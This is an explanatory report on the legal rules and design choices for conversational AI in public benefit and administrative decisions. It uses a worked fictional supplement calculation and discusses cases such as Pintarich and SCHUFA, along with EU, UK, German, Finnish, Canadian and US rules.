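# Human authority and the right to challenge public decisions that involve conversational AI

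## What a public decision consists of and where conversational AI enters it

An administrative decision is a public body's binding determination of one person's rights, benefits or duties, such as a tax bill or the refusal of a residence permit. Public bodies in many countries now use conversational AI in the process leading to these decisions. This is software that exchanges ordinary language with a person by text or voice. Some of these systems answer questions on a government website. Others take applications, summarize interviews for the officials who decide, or help people understand letters about their case. These uses differ a good deal in how much harm an error does and who is likely to notice it.

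### One decision in six steps

Imagine a monthly supplement for people on low pay. The benefit and the applicant are both fictional. The supplement equals 600 minus 40% of income above 1,200, with income averaged over three months. The applicant earned 1,450, 1,450 and 1,900, so the sum runs as follows:

- Average income: (1,450 + 1,450 + 1,900) ÷ 3 = 1,600
- Income above the threshold: 1,600 − 1,200 = 400
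- Award: 600 − (40% of 400) = 600 − 160 = 440

The correct award is 440 a month. Someone with an average of 1,200 or less would get the full 600, and the supplement falls to zero at 2,700. It takes six steps to get from the applicant's first enquiry to a sound award and to correct any mistakes.

1. Gather information. The public body asks for what the rule needs, here three months of pay, and the applicant answers and sends in payslips.
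2. Establish facts. Someone settles what the evidence proves: how much the applicant earned, in which months, and whether there was any other income.
3. Apply the rules. The rule turns those facts into a figure.
4. Approve. An official, the public employee who answers for the first decision, adopts the figure, and from then on it has legal force.
5. Give reasons. The public body tells the applicant which facts and which law the decision rests on, and how the one led to the other.
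6. Review. If the applicant disputes the result, a reviewer, who may be a person or a tribunal, examines it.

In real offices, these steps can overlap. An official may go back for a missing payslip halfway through the arithmetic, and in some systems approval is little more than the click that ends the calculation. The division is still useful because an error in one step carries into the next. Suppose someone records the latest month's pay, 1,900, as the applicant's regular income. Even if the arithmetic that follows is correct, the result is 320, which is 120 too little every month. An official who checks only the arithmetic won't find the error. Either somebody has to look at the payslips again, or the reasons given for the decision have to mention the 1,900 so that the applicant can spot it.

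### Why a public body is not a shop

A shop can put a chatbot on its website with few formalities. If the answers are poor, customers complain or buy elsewhere, and at worst the two sides dispute a contract that both chose to make. A public body, by contrast, can grant, withhold or reclaim money whether or not the person agrees. *AI and Public Administration* (Nešpor, Jareš and Klimentová, 2026) describes authorities as bodies that both decide on people's rights and duties and provide public services. The two functions are easy to confuse when a single chat window offers both.

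People also cannot turn to another provider for a public decision. Nobody can take their tax return to a rival tax office, and an applicant who loses the supplement cannot get it from a competitor. This makes the warning in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) more serious: a mistake about eligibility could deprive people of essential support. US states are bringing AI into benefit programmes to reduce their staff's caseloads, and advocates see little evidence of safeguards.

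The law usually attaches duties to this power. A benefits office that refuses a claim must normally give reasons, and the claimant can normally ask for a review, whereas a shop seldom has to justify turning a customer away. In the European Union, Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights sets out a right to good administration, which includes a right to be heard and a duty on the administration to give reasons. Nešpor and colleagues read it as also covering the right to know who took the decision, and argue that full automation puts such guarantees at risk unless there are clear arrangements for human oversight and appeal. Reasons and review also depend on each other. An applicant who reads "income: 1,900" knows what to dispute, which is hard to tell from the figure 320 alone.

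### What the software does

Most new conversational AI runs on a large language model, a system trained on text to generate likely continuations of whatever text it receives. As a result, it can answer almost any question fluently, but some of its statements are false, an error that engineers call hallucination.

Public bodies commonly try to limit invented answers by making the model work from official pages. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, uses retrieval-augmented generation, which, according to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), combines semantic search with generative AI. Software looks for passages close in meaning to the question, and the model writes an answer from them. This reduces invention but does not eliminate it. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the government's user guidance, warns that such tools can hallucinate, and the chatbot attaches links to each answer so that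 people can check it.

*When citizens meet the chatbot* (Alishani and Homburg, 2025) cites earlier studies describing more than a hundred government chatbots in over 50 countries. Most answer common questions or lead people through a fixed script, while fewer carry out transactions.

### Four jobs for conversational AI

Conversational AI is most commonly used to give general information. On 14 May 2026, Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) launched GOV.UK Chat in the government's phone app, which lets people ask questions in everyday language about some 80,000 pages of guidance. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions in the weeks after a quiet release in March. The chatbot does not attempt to give advice. It tells people not to share personal information and filters out any they do share. For personal figures, the government's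 press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, mentions links to calculators and a benefits eligibility checker. A chatbot of this kind could tell the applicant that the supplement exists and depends on three months' income, but it should not tell them that they will get 440.

It is harder for outsiders to judge how good the answers are. A British tax charity put common tax questions to the chatbot in May 2026. LITRG's *New GOV.UK chatbot* reports helpful answers to some straightforward questions, such as whether £5,000 of bank interest calls for a tax return, and limitations elsewhere. This was a spot check, so it doesn't provide an error rate. The Canadian tax authority separates general questions from personal ones partly through the login. Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA's online chat services* describes a generative chatbot for general tax questions and a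 chat with human agents that people can use only from inside their own account.

Giving general information is not one of the six steps, but it can still cause harm. Someone who wrongly concludes from a chatbot's answer that they do not qualify may never apply, which leaves no decision to challenge and no case file (the collected record of one decision) in which anyone could find the error.

A chatbot that takes an application enters the six steps at the gathering of information. The clearest current example is Diia.AI, an assistant in Ukraine's national services app and portal. A person types that they need a residency certificate, and the system produces one within minutes, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). For an income certificate, it fills in the data itself and sends the document to the person's email and account. The ministry's *A year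 of AI-driven transformation* reports that more than 200,000 people have used the assistant. Both accounts come from the operator, and the product was still in open beta testing in May 2026. Certificates are also an easy case, since they mostly restate what the state already has on record. The fictional supplement would be harder, because the chatbot would have to ask about the right three months and handle an applicant who replies with their usual pay instead.

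A chat window that only gives information can later be used to take applications. America.gov, which the US government launched on 29 September 2026, draws on more than 29,000 official sources and for now only gives information. The plan is for it to support forms, applications and renewals from 2027 (Oberoi, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, 2026). The president has also ordered agencies to integrate many of their services with the site (Robles, *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*, 2026). Once the site takes applications, a sentence that would have been only a query in 2026 may become a statement on which somebody's benefit depends, and users will need some way to tell which it is.

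Some evidence suggests that people already distinguish between using a chatbot for information and using one to obtain a service. Alishani and Homburg asked 1,058 people in Estonia to imagine encounters with a government chatbot. Privacy concerns were related to whether respondents would use a chatbot to obtain a service, but not to whether they would use one for information. The study measured stated intentions in a country long used to digital government, so it is weak evidence of what people elsewhere would do with a real claim at stake.

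Summarising for an official involves no conversation with the applicant, but it belongs here because the same kind of model processes what the applicant said. Britain's Home Office uses such a tool on the transcripts of asylum interviews, and all its asylum caseworkers have had it since April 2026. The minister Alex Norris told Parliament that month, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), that the tool is an aid to casework and that officials cannot use it to decide a claim. The campaign group Open Rights Group objects in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that the tool writes new text and so can reframe or omit facts that matter. The group wants the tool suspended, and cites the Home Office's own pilot, in which 9% of summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. The minister and the campaigners can both be right. The official still takes the decision, but partly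 on facts as a model has reworded them, so the tool affects how facts are established even though it does not decide the claim.

Some tools for officials instead answer questions about the rules. Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026) describes one for US caseworkers who handle food aid. A caseworker can ask how a change in a client's income would affect benefits, and the tool gives a plain-language answer with sources and suggested next steps. The caseworker still decides whether the client is eligible.

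The remaining job is to explain a result to the person it concerns, and there is little public evidence of chatbots doing this. The US tax authority introduced bots in 2023 for people who had received notices about possibly underreported income, but according to Don't Mess With Taxes' *New IRS bots available to help resolve tax payment notices* (2023), they were for basic questions. India's tax chatbot Kar Saathi, new in 2026, comes closer. A2Z Taxcorp's *AI-powered Kar Saathi launched for filing taxes* lists help with responding to notices among its functions, though a list of functions is weak evidence of how well any of them works. Strobl and Collarana Vargas's *BAföG-Chatbot* presents a German demonstration that connects a language model to a separate tool for calculating student grants. The chatbot then explains technical terms and passages of the statute. None of this explains to a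 person how their own award was decided. To do that, a system would need the record of the facts and steps behind the 440, as well as a good general account of the rule.

People also ask about benefits and permits on commercial assistants that no public body runs. *RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026) cites a survey in which 21% of Australians reported using generative AI to find information about government services. The three World Bank researchers tested how well AI models could describe public services in 166 countries, and how well automated agents could reach a service online. In every country the descriptions scored higher. The description scores reflect whether official sources supported an answer, which is not quite the same as whether it was right, and the agents looked for only one service, usually a birth certificate. Still, the result suggests that people will often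 get bad guidance through systems where no official is accountable for it.

### Which steps need a person

Nešpor and colleagues sort the uses of these tools by legal effect. Internal uses only help an office run its own work, external uses serve the public without affecting anyone's rights, and "quasi-external" uses play a part in decisions about rights and duties. The asylum summariser is hard to classify this way because it processes documents, which they count as an internal use, but a refusal may rest partly on its summaries. It seems safer to ask which of the six steps a tool's output feeds into.

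The rest of this report depends on which steps software may perform and which need a person who answers for them. To answer for a step, a person must be able to explain its result and have the power to change it.

Some existing rules already apply to individual steps of a decision, so which task the software takes over matters more than whether it can converse. CBPP's *SNAP & Medicaid Telephonic Signature Toolkit* notes that in US food aid, a telephone application can also serve as the required interview if merit staff (public employees hired under civil-service rules) conduct it. FNS, the federal agency that oversees the programme, regards bots themselves as not much different from the automated eligibility systems that states already run. When a state introduces bots as a major change, they must meet the existing requirements, including the one on merit staff.

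People may not need to carry out every step of a public decision. Austria automates tax assessments, and Denmark values homes with statistical models and leaves unusual features to a manual check at the end. Neither system is conversational. Nešpor and colleagues also cite a study in which some age groups thought automated decisions fairer than human ones. But automated steps still involve human judgement. Alishani and Homburg describe research in which discretion moves from the counter to the back office, where specialists adjust the models and workflows. Whoever words the chatbot's question about income therefore settles part of every applicant's case in advance.

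In the fictional case, hardly anyone would insist that an official do the division by hand when a rules engine (software that applies written legal rules) can do it. Whether the 1,900 belongs in the average, and who must correct the award if it does not, are questions of a different kind. How much of this a public body may hand to software depends first on the law.

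## Who may lawfully make the decision

A public body that wants to automate part of a decision has four legal questions to answer in order, because a "no" to an early one can end the project. The first is who holds the power to decide and whether the law lets software exercise it. The second is whether the case calls for discretion, the third is whether a person really takes part in the decision, and the fourth is whether the system counts as high-risk under AI-specific rules. Most of these rules predate today's chatbots, and the two leading court cases concern a template letter and a credit score.

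### The holder of the power

A benefits office has only the powers that a statute gives it. The statute usually gives those powers to a minister or commissioner, who could not decide every claim personally, so the law lets officials act in that person's name. Software holds no office and cannot be held accountable, so legislators who want it to make decisions usually authorize this expressly. Section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make the minister's decisions as long as an officer is responsible for its operation. Australian social security law lets the department's head arrange for programs to make decisions "under the Secretary's control", and treats those decisions as the Secretary's own. Sweden's general law on administrative procedure lists automation as one of the ways to make a decision.

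A program that applies fixed rules fits these provisions easily. If an outside supplier can change a large language model from month to month, it is less clear that anyone controls the model in the required sense. A public body would do well to settle this question before launch.

The clearest example of the risk of having no such provision is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Pintarich owed the tax office about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 of interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. In early December 2014 a tax officer discussed the debt with both of them, then typed details into a template system, which produced and sent a letter that the officer never read. In the letter the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, which included estimated interest, by 30 January 2015. Relying on the letter,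 Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The office later said it had never decided on the waiver. It refused the request in May 2015, and a year later it waived only a very small part of the interest.

All three appeal judges read the letter as Pintarich had, to mean that the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But two of them, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive the interest needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had made up his mind about the payment date but had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much. The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair.

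Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the officer acted within the office's normal practices and whether outsiders would take the result for a decision. On that view, the unread letter was no different from one that an officer dictates, a typist gets wrong and the officer signs without checking. Kerr thought it would undermine basic principles of administrative law if an office could disown what it had sent out by pointing to its officer's private thoughts. The judge added that the expectation of a human mental process before a decision was perhaps "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal that October, so the majority's view stands.

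The majority's test has awkward results for a chat service. If a chatbot writes "your supplement of 440 is approved" before any official has looked at the claim, and no statute treats its output as a decision, then on the majority's reasoning the applicant has no award, even if they have already signed a lease because of the message. If the chatbot refuses the claim instead, there may be no decision to appeal against, because nobody reached a conclusion. The majority called its test a general statement that may not suit every issue, so later courts have some room to depart from it. But it is safer to obtain a clear statutory basis, or to stop the chatbot from producing anything that looks like an outcome until an official has decided.

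Later Australian reform has dealt more with transparency than with what counts as a decision. The government consulted on a general framework for automated decisions in late 2024. From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act require agencies to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that programs make or substantially help to make, though such a notice would not have helped Pintarich.

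### Discretion

Even where software may decide, the law can reserve some cases for people, such as those that call for discretion, where an official may choose between lawful outcomes. The fictional supplement leaves no discretion, because the formula gives a single figure once the income is known. If the rule also let the office ignore an unusual month when counting it would be unfair, two officials could lawfully disagree about the 1,900.

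Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the case involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment", an evaluation that courts largely leave to the authority, such as an exam mark. The version of the supplement with an exception for unfairness would fail this test.

However, this provision does not govern most German benefits or taxes, which have their own procedural codes. For social benefits, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code permits full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also take account of relevant facts that the person supplies and the automated process would otherwise miss. If an applicant writes that the 1,900 includes a one-off bonus, that may be such a fact. A chatbot that records only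 the number, even correctly, could therefore put the authority in breach of the law.

In Finland, the test is instead whether the authority can settle the relevant questions in advance. In 2019 the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman found that the tax authority's automated decisions lacked a proper legal basis, and new rules took effect in May 2023. An authority may now automate a case if nothing in it requires individual consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The automated part must follow processing rules that people have drawn up in advance from the applicable law. An official could therefore decide whether the bonus counts and leave the sum and the notice to software. Letting a language model work out how to treat the bonus would be very hard to reconcile with the requirement for rules drawn up in advance.

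France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. A language model with fixed weights does not revise its own rules between cases, so the ruling's literal wording might not cover it. But the Council's underlying concern was that the authority must be able to explain in detail how the algorithm reached its result, which is a harder requirement for a language model to meet.

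Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, as amended in June 2025, bases the required level of human involvement on the harm a decision could do. The directive is a Treasury Board instruction to federal departments and covers systems that support an official's decision as well as those that replace it. A department fills in an impact questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, where effects tend to be reversible and short, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two.

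These approaches can give opposite answers. Applying a rigid formula involves no discretion, so section 35a would not prevent automation if another law permitted it, but the Canadian directive might well require a person to decide if a family could lose its home. For a small discretionary grant, section 35a could rule out automation while the directive allowed it. Neither test covers all the judgement in a case. Whether a payslip proves regular earnings or a one-off payment is a question of fact, not discretion in the German sense, but it may need more thought than applying the law afterwards.

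### Decisions without meaningful human involvement

The third check is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A benefits office rarely has a contract with a claimant, and consent is doubtful when the claimant needs the money. In practice, a public body that wants to fully automate such decisions therefore needs a law that authorises it.

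The Court of Justice of the European Union widened the reach of Article 22 in its December 2023 SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA gave OQ the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that its clients made the decisions.

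The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. One main reason was the referring German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The other was that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe people an explanation, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score was produced. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person does not invoke it.

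This reasoning extends fairly naturally to a recommendation. If software marks a claim "refuse" and officials nearly always follow it, the recommendation has the same practical effect as the score. Otherwise, a public body could avoid Article 22 by adding an official who clicks "confirm". The EU's data protection authorities had already ruled that out in their 2018 guidelines. One counterargument is that a benefits office normally holds both the recommendation and the file, so the claimant can demand an explanation from the same body that decides, which makes the gap that troubled the Court smaller. That argument is weaker if the office buys the tool from a company that keeps its workings secret.

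The SCHUFA judgment is harder to apply to an AI summary. A summary proposes no outcome, whereas the SCHUFA score was a prediction about a person, which is a form of profiling (automated evaluation of personal characteristics). If a summary shortens a long interview and the official still weighs the claim, Article 22 probably does not apply. But the supplement depends on a single fact. If the model writes "regular monthly income: 1,900" and the official enters it without opening the payslips, the figure of 320 follows automatically, and the official has contributed as little as the loan officer who had a poor score on the screen. The reasoning in SCHUFA supports treating this as an automated decision, but the Court was addressing a probability value, and its wording does not clearly cover a summary used in this way.

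A service team should record how often officials disagree with the software and whether they open the original documents. Agreement in 98% of cases proves little by itself, because officials should often agree with a tool that is usually right. Agreement would be more worrying in cases where the payslips contradicted the software's summary.

### Britain's replacement for Article 22

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and significant if it has a legal effect or a similarly significant one. The effect need not be harmful, so an award counts as well as a refusal. The rules for law enforcement, in the Data Protection Act's *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) provisions, refer to an adverse legal effect. Ministers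 can specify by regulation which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful.

The main change is that a public body no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". The public body must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It also still needs a statutory power to decide, because data protection law does not supply one. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new provisions apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

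Stricter rules remain for special category data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or trade union membership. A solely automated decision based even partly on such data needs either explicit consent, or a basis in contract or law together with a substantial public interest. Benefits offices will often face this restriction, because disability claims involve health data and even an ordinary payslip can show sick pay or a union subscription. A system that reads only the payslip's total may avoid the restriction, but a language model that processes the whole document is harder to defend, since the office may not be able to show that the other lines had no influence on the decision.

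The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), published on 31 March 2026, covers when the rules apply and what the safeguards require. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. The ICO plans to withdraw its older guidance once it finalises the new text. Its draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The inconsistency matters because the regime covers only decisions without such involvement. SCHUFA does not bind British courts, because it was decided after the UK left the EU's legal order, but they may take it into account.

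### The EU's proposed reform

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. The proposal would turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make such decisions. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it.

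The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, resisted the first part. The digital rights network EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. The June 2026 draft of the negotiating mandate, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to such decisions, in recital 38 of its explanatory preamble. The same recital keeps the Commission's second change, under which the fact that a human could make a decision required by a contract does not prevent an organisation from automating it. It adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated solutions should choose the least intrusive.

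Governments did not adopt the June draft. *Digital Omnibus* (AAVIT, 2026) reports that a group led by Germany asked for more time, and the item came off the agenda. On 21 October, ambassadors agreed a revised mandate, document 14756/26 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). White's summary in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* concentrates on personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, and does not mention automated decisions. This omission is weak evidence that the June wording survived, so anyone relying on Article 22 or recital 38 would need to check the text in the October document.

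None of this is law yet. Talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects that in February 2027, citing the German news site netzpolitik.org. The contract change would matter far more to banks and insurers than to benefits offices, which mostly rely on the exception for decisions that a law authorises.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

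The last check applies to the system as a product, whether or not an official signs each decision. Apart from outright bans, the EU AI Act of 2024 imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the areas concerned. One entry covers AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Another covers AI that helps authorities examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits.

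Under the Act's preamble, software that only executes rules defined solely by people does not count as AI. The Act therefore probably does not cover a conventional rules engine, even one that sets the amount of the supplement, but it does cover a language model that supplies the income figure.

A listed system is exempt from high-risk status if it does only limited work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for someone else's assessment, and poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome. The preamble gives file handling and document translation as examples of such work. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

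A chatbot that only explains the supplement to the public falls outside the benefits entry, because it doesn't evaluate anyone's eligibility. One that collects payslips and checks that all three months are there probably qualifies for the exemption. A tool that recommends an award is high-risk on almost any reading. Summarisers are again harder to classify. Sorting and indexing a file is preparation, but a summary can materially influence the outcome by limiting which facts the official sees, and one that assesses a person's finances or credibility may amount to profiling. A public body that claims the exemption has to document its assessment, and "the official decides" would be a weak justification if the official depends on the summary.

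Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), interpret, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the public body using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to take every decision. A fully automated benefit decision could comply with the AI Act and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR, so a public body has to check both.

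These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the timetable. The new date for Annex III systems, including those for access to essential services, is 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system kept its original date (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so it already applies to public chatbots.

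Public authorities sometimes cite a later date, 2 August 2030. It comes from the transitional rule in Article 111(2) and benefits only older systems:

- If a high-risk system intended for public authorities was on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 and its design has not changed significantly since, its provider and the authorities using it have until 2 August 2030 to comply.
- If the design of such a system changes significantly on or after 2 December 2027, the duties apply from then on.
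- A system that first comes onto the market or into use on or after 2 December 2027 must comply from the start.

The Commission explained in its proposal for the amendment that one unit on the market before the deadline protects later units of the same model, if the design stays the same. An authority could therefore install an older product in 2028 and still have this protection. Conversational systems may lose it sooner than most, since replacing the underlying language model could well count as a significant change.

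### US federal agencies

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The main federal rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including on access to government services. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers. "Principal basis" is close to the "draws strongly" test in SCHUFA, so an official's signature does not by itself exempt a system from the rules. The memorandum does not bind the states, which run food aid under the separate requirement for merit staff.

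| Regime | Can software decide alone? | What if an official relies on AI advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, after *Pintarich* | Safely only where a statute treats the output as a decision | The official must actually reach a conclusion |
| Germany, section 35a | Yes, if a law permits it and there is no discretion or margin of assessment | Section 35a does not apply |
| Germany, social benefits | Yes, unless there is reason for an official to handle the case | The rule on full automation does not apply |
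| Finland | Yes, under rules drawn up in advance, if nothing needs individual consideration | An official can consider those parts and software can complete the case |
| Canada, federal | Yes, at the two lower impact levels | The directive still applies, and a person takes the final decision at the upper two levels |
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Only with a contract, a law or explicit consent; a public body usually needs a law | May count as automated if the official draws strongly on the output |
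| UK, since February 2026 | Yes, with safeguards; stricter rules for special category data | Outside these rules if the official's involvement is meaningful |
| EU AI Act | The Act does not forbid it, but high-risk systems need human oversight from 2 December 2027 | The same duties apply if the system is high-risk |
| US, federal agencies | The memorandum does not forbid it, but sets minimum practices | The same practices apply if the output is a principal basis for the decision |

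## Gathering a citizen's information through conversation

The right official can apply the right law and still reach a wrong decision if the facts are wrong. In a chat service, those facts come from a conversation. Suppose a chatbot asks an applicant for the fictional supplement about monthly income. The applicant answers "usually 1,450, but 1,900 last month", and the system records 1,900. The applicant told the truth, but the record now lists one month's pay under a label that suggests a regular wage. Nothing in the record looks incomplete, so an official has no obvious reason to question it.

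### From an answer to a recorded fact

Software that conducts an interview has to choose a question, interpret the answer, ask again if the answer is unclear, fill in the fields and get the applicant to confirm them. The income error starts with the choice of question. The rule uses pay for three particular months, and "monthly income" doesn't correspond to any of them. A service team can avoid this mismatch by starting from the rule and creating a separate question and field for each fact the rule uses.

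Software can also skip a question. *Evaluating the Challenges of LLMs in Real-world Medical Follow-up* (2025) counted such errors when language models ran medical questionnaires. Three models made six, four and one of these errors on a 45-question form, and 13, seven and five on another form. Some models also ended the conversation early. These are raw counts for models from 2025, so they don't give a current error rate.

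A skipped question does more harm if the software fills the gap with a guess. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) compared six interviews by clinicians with ten by a language model. Both the clinicians and the model recorded answers on topics that had never come up, the model 2.5 times as often per session. Every guess was "no", and 95% of the model's were correct because most were on topics where "no" is the usual answer. The sample is tiny, but the same thing could easily happen in a benefits office. A chatbot that enters "no other income" without asking will usually be right, but its errors will all affect people who do have other income, and they may later have to repay money. It is safer for ordinary rule-based software to keep the list of required questions and block submission of the claim until each one has an answer or an explicit "not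 known".

The wording of a question can also affect the answer. "So you earn about 1,900 a month?" encourages a yes, particularly from someone who assumes that the office already knows. Lauritsen and Westermann (2026), in *In With the Old*, warn against excessive suggestiveness in chatbots that help people write statements for court, and expect some critics to call such help "coaching the witness". Asking several questions at once is another risk. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 15 people talked to an AI interviewer that had been instructed to ask one question at a time, yet 28.7% of the turns that contained a question contained several. If a chatbot asks whether the applicant had a bonus or any other income, a "yes" could mean either. Since instructions to the model are not enough, people should write and test in advance the exact wording of any question on which money depends.

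When someone answers by telephone, a transcription program has to turn the answer into text before a model can interpret it, and some callers will also need translation. Suppose an applicant uses a word that means take-home pay in their own language, and the translation says "income". If the rule counts pay before tax, the figure will be wrong even though the number was transcribed correctly. The office can reduce this risk by keeping the original words beside the translation, confirming the answer in the applicant's language, and offering a human interpreter when there seems to be a misunderstanding.

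If a citizen gives their wage as "usually 1,450, but 1,900 last month", the service should ask a follow-up question. A range check would not catch this answer, because 1,900 is an ordinary wage. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, reports that they can flag ambiguous or out-of-range answers and ask again, but finds the quality of their follow-up questions unclear. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, only 4.9% of all turns probed an answer more deeply, so a service cannot rely on the model to do this on its own. Designers can instead set specific triggers for follow-up questions, such as two figures for one field, or words like "usually", "about" and "except".

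When the software fills in the fields, it needs a way to leave one empty. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes records of patient calls in which each field holds either a value of the right type or a special symbol for "not filled". *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) sets a similar rule for an interviewing agent, which should ask instead of assuming and acknowledge gaps instead of filling them with inferences. On these principles, the applicant's one sentence would produce this record:

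| Field | Value | Basis | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, latest month | 1,900 | "1,900 last month" | Check against the payslip |
| Pay, one month earlier | Not filled | "usually 1,450" | Ask for the figure |
| Pay, two months earlier | Not filled | "usually 1,450" | Ask for the figure |
| Reason for the higher pay | Not filled | None given | Ask an open question |
| Other income | Not filled | None given | Ask separately |

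The two earlier months stay empty because "usually" does not prove that the applicant earned exactly 1,450 in each. Recording 1,450 as the regular income would also be a guess, and it would lead to an overpayment that the office might later reclaim.

The applicant should then confirm the record, but a poor confirmation screen will miss this error. If it reads "Monthly income: 1,900. Is this correct?", someone who did earn 1,900 last month may well press yes. A better screen names each month, shows the applicant's own words next to the figure, and lets them correct one line without starting again. People also seem to like hearing their answers back. Participants in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* saw paraphrases of their answers, but not social filler, as a sign of listening. Repetition makes a call longer, which is a problem on a slow phone line.

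### Fixed forms, free conversation and a combination

A fixed form puts the same questions to everyone in the same order. A team can test it thoroughly and easily show that two applicants got equal treatment. But people have to fit their situation into its categories. Atlanta's chatbot for non-emergency city services has the same problem because it matches keywords and then offers a list of options. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact*, analysed 144 user comments and interviewed 16 people. One user had to report a sidewalk problem as a street problem to get a case opened. Another asked, "Why do I have to play 50 questions to get my garbage collected?"

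In a free conversation, people can begin with whatever seems important to them and ask what a term means, and the software can follow up on details that a form's designers did not anticipate. But the conversation may not cover every required fact, and two people with the same circumstances may get quite different interviews.

The third design keeps a fixed set of fields but lets the conversation vary. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) presents a telephone agent of this kind, built for an Indian charity that enrols mothers in a health programme. One language model extracts every answer it can find in what the caller has just said. Ordinary software then checks the values (a phone number must have ten digits, for example), stores them and selects the next question, which a second language model phrases in natural Hindi. So a caller who volunteers three facts at once doesn't have to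 repeat them, and the models cannot drop a required field.

Some evidence suggests that flexible questioning also gathers more information. *Optimal Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Clinical Field Recovery* (2026) compared ways of choosing questions in psychiatric intake. Asking questions in a fixed clinical order recovered an average of 84.8% of the target facts, while letting a language model choose each next question recovered 95.4%. The gap grew to 29 percentage points with guarded patients who gave short answers. This supports the combined design more than free conversation, because the model chose from a prepared bank of questions and had a defined list of facts to find. The fixed order also used the fewest words on average, so it may be enough for a short, simple claim.

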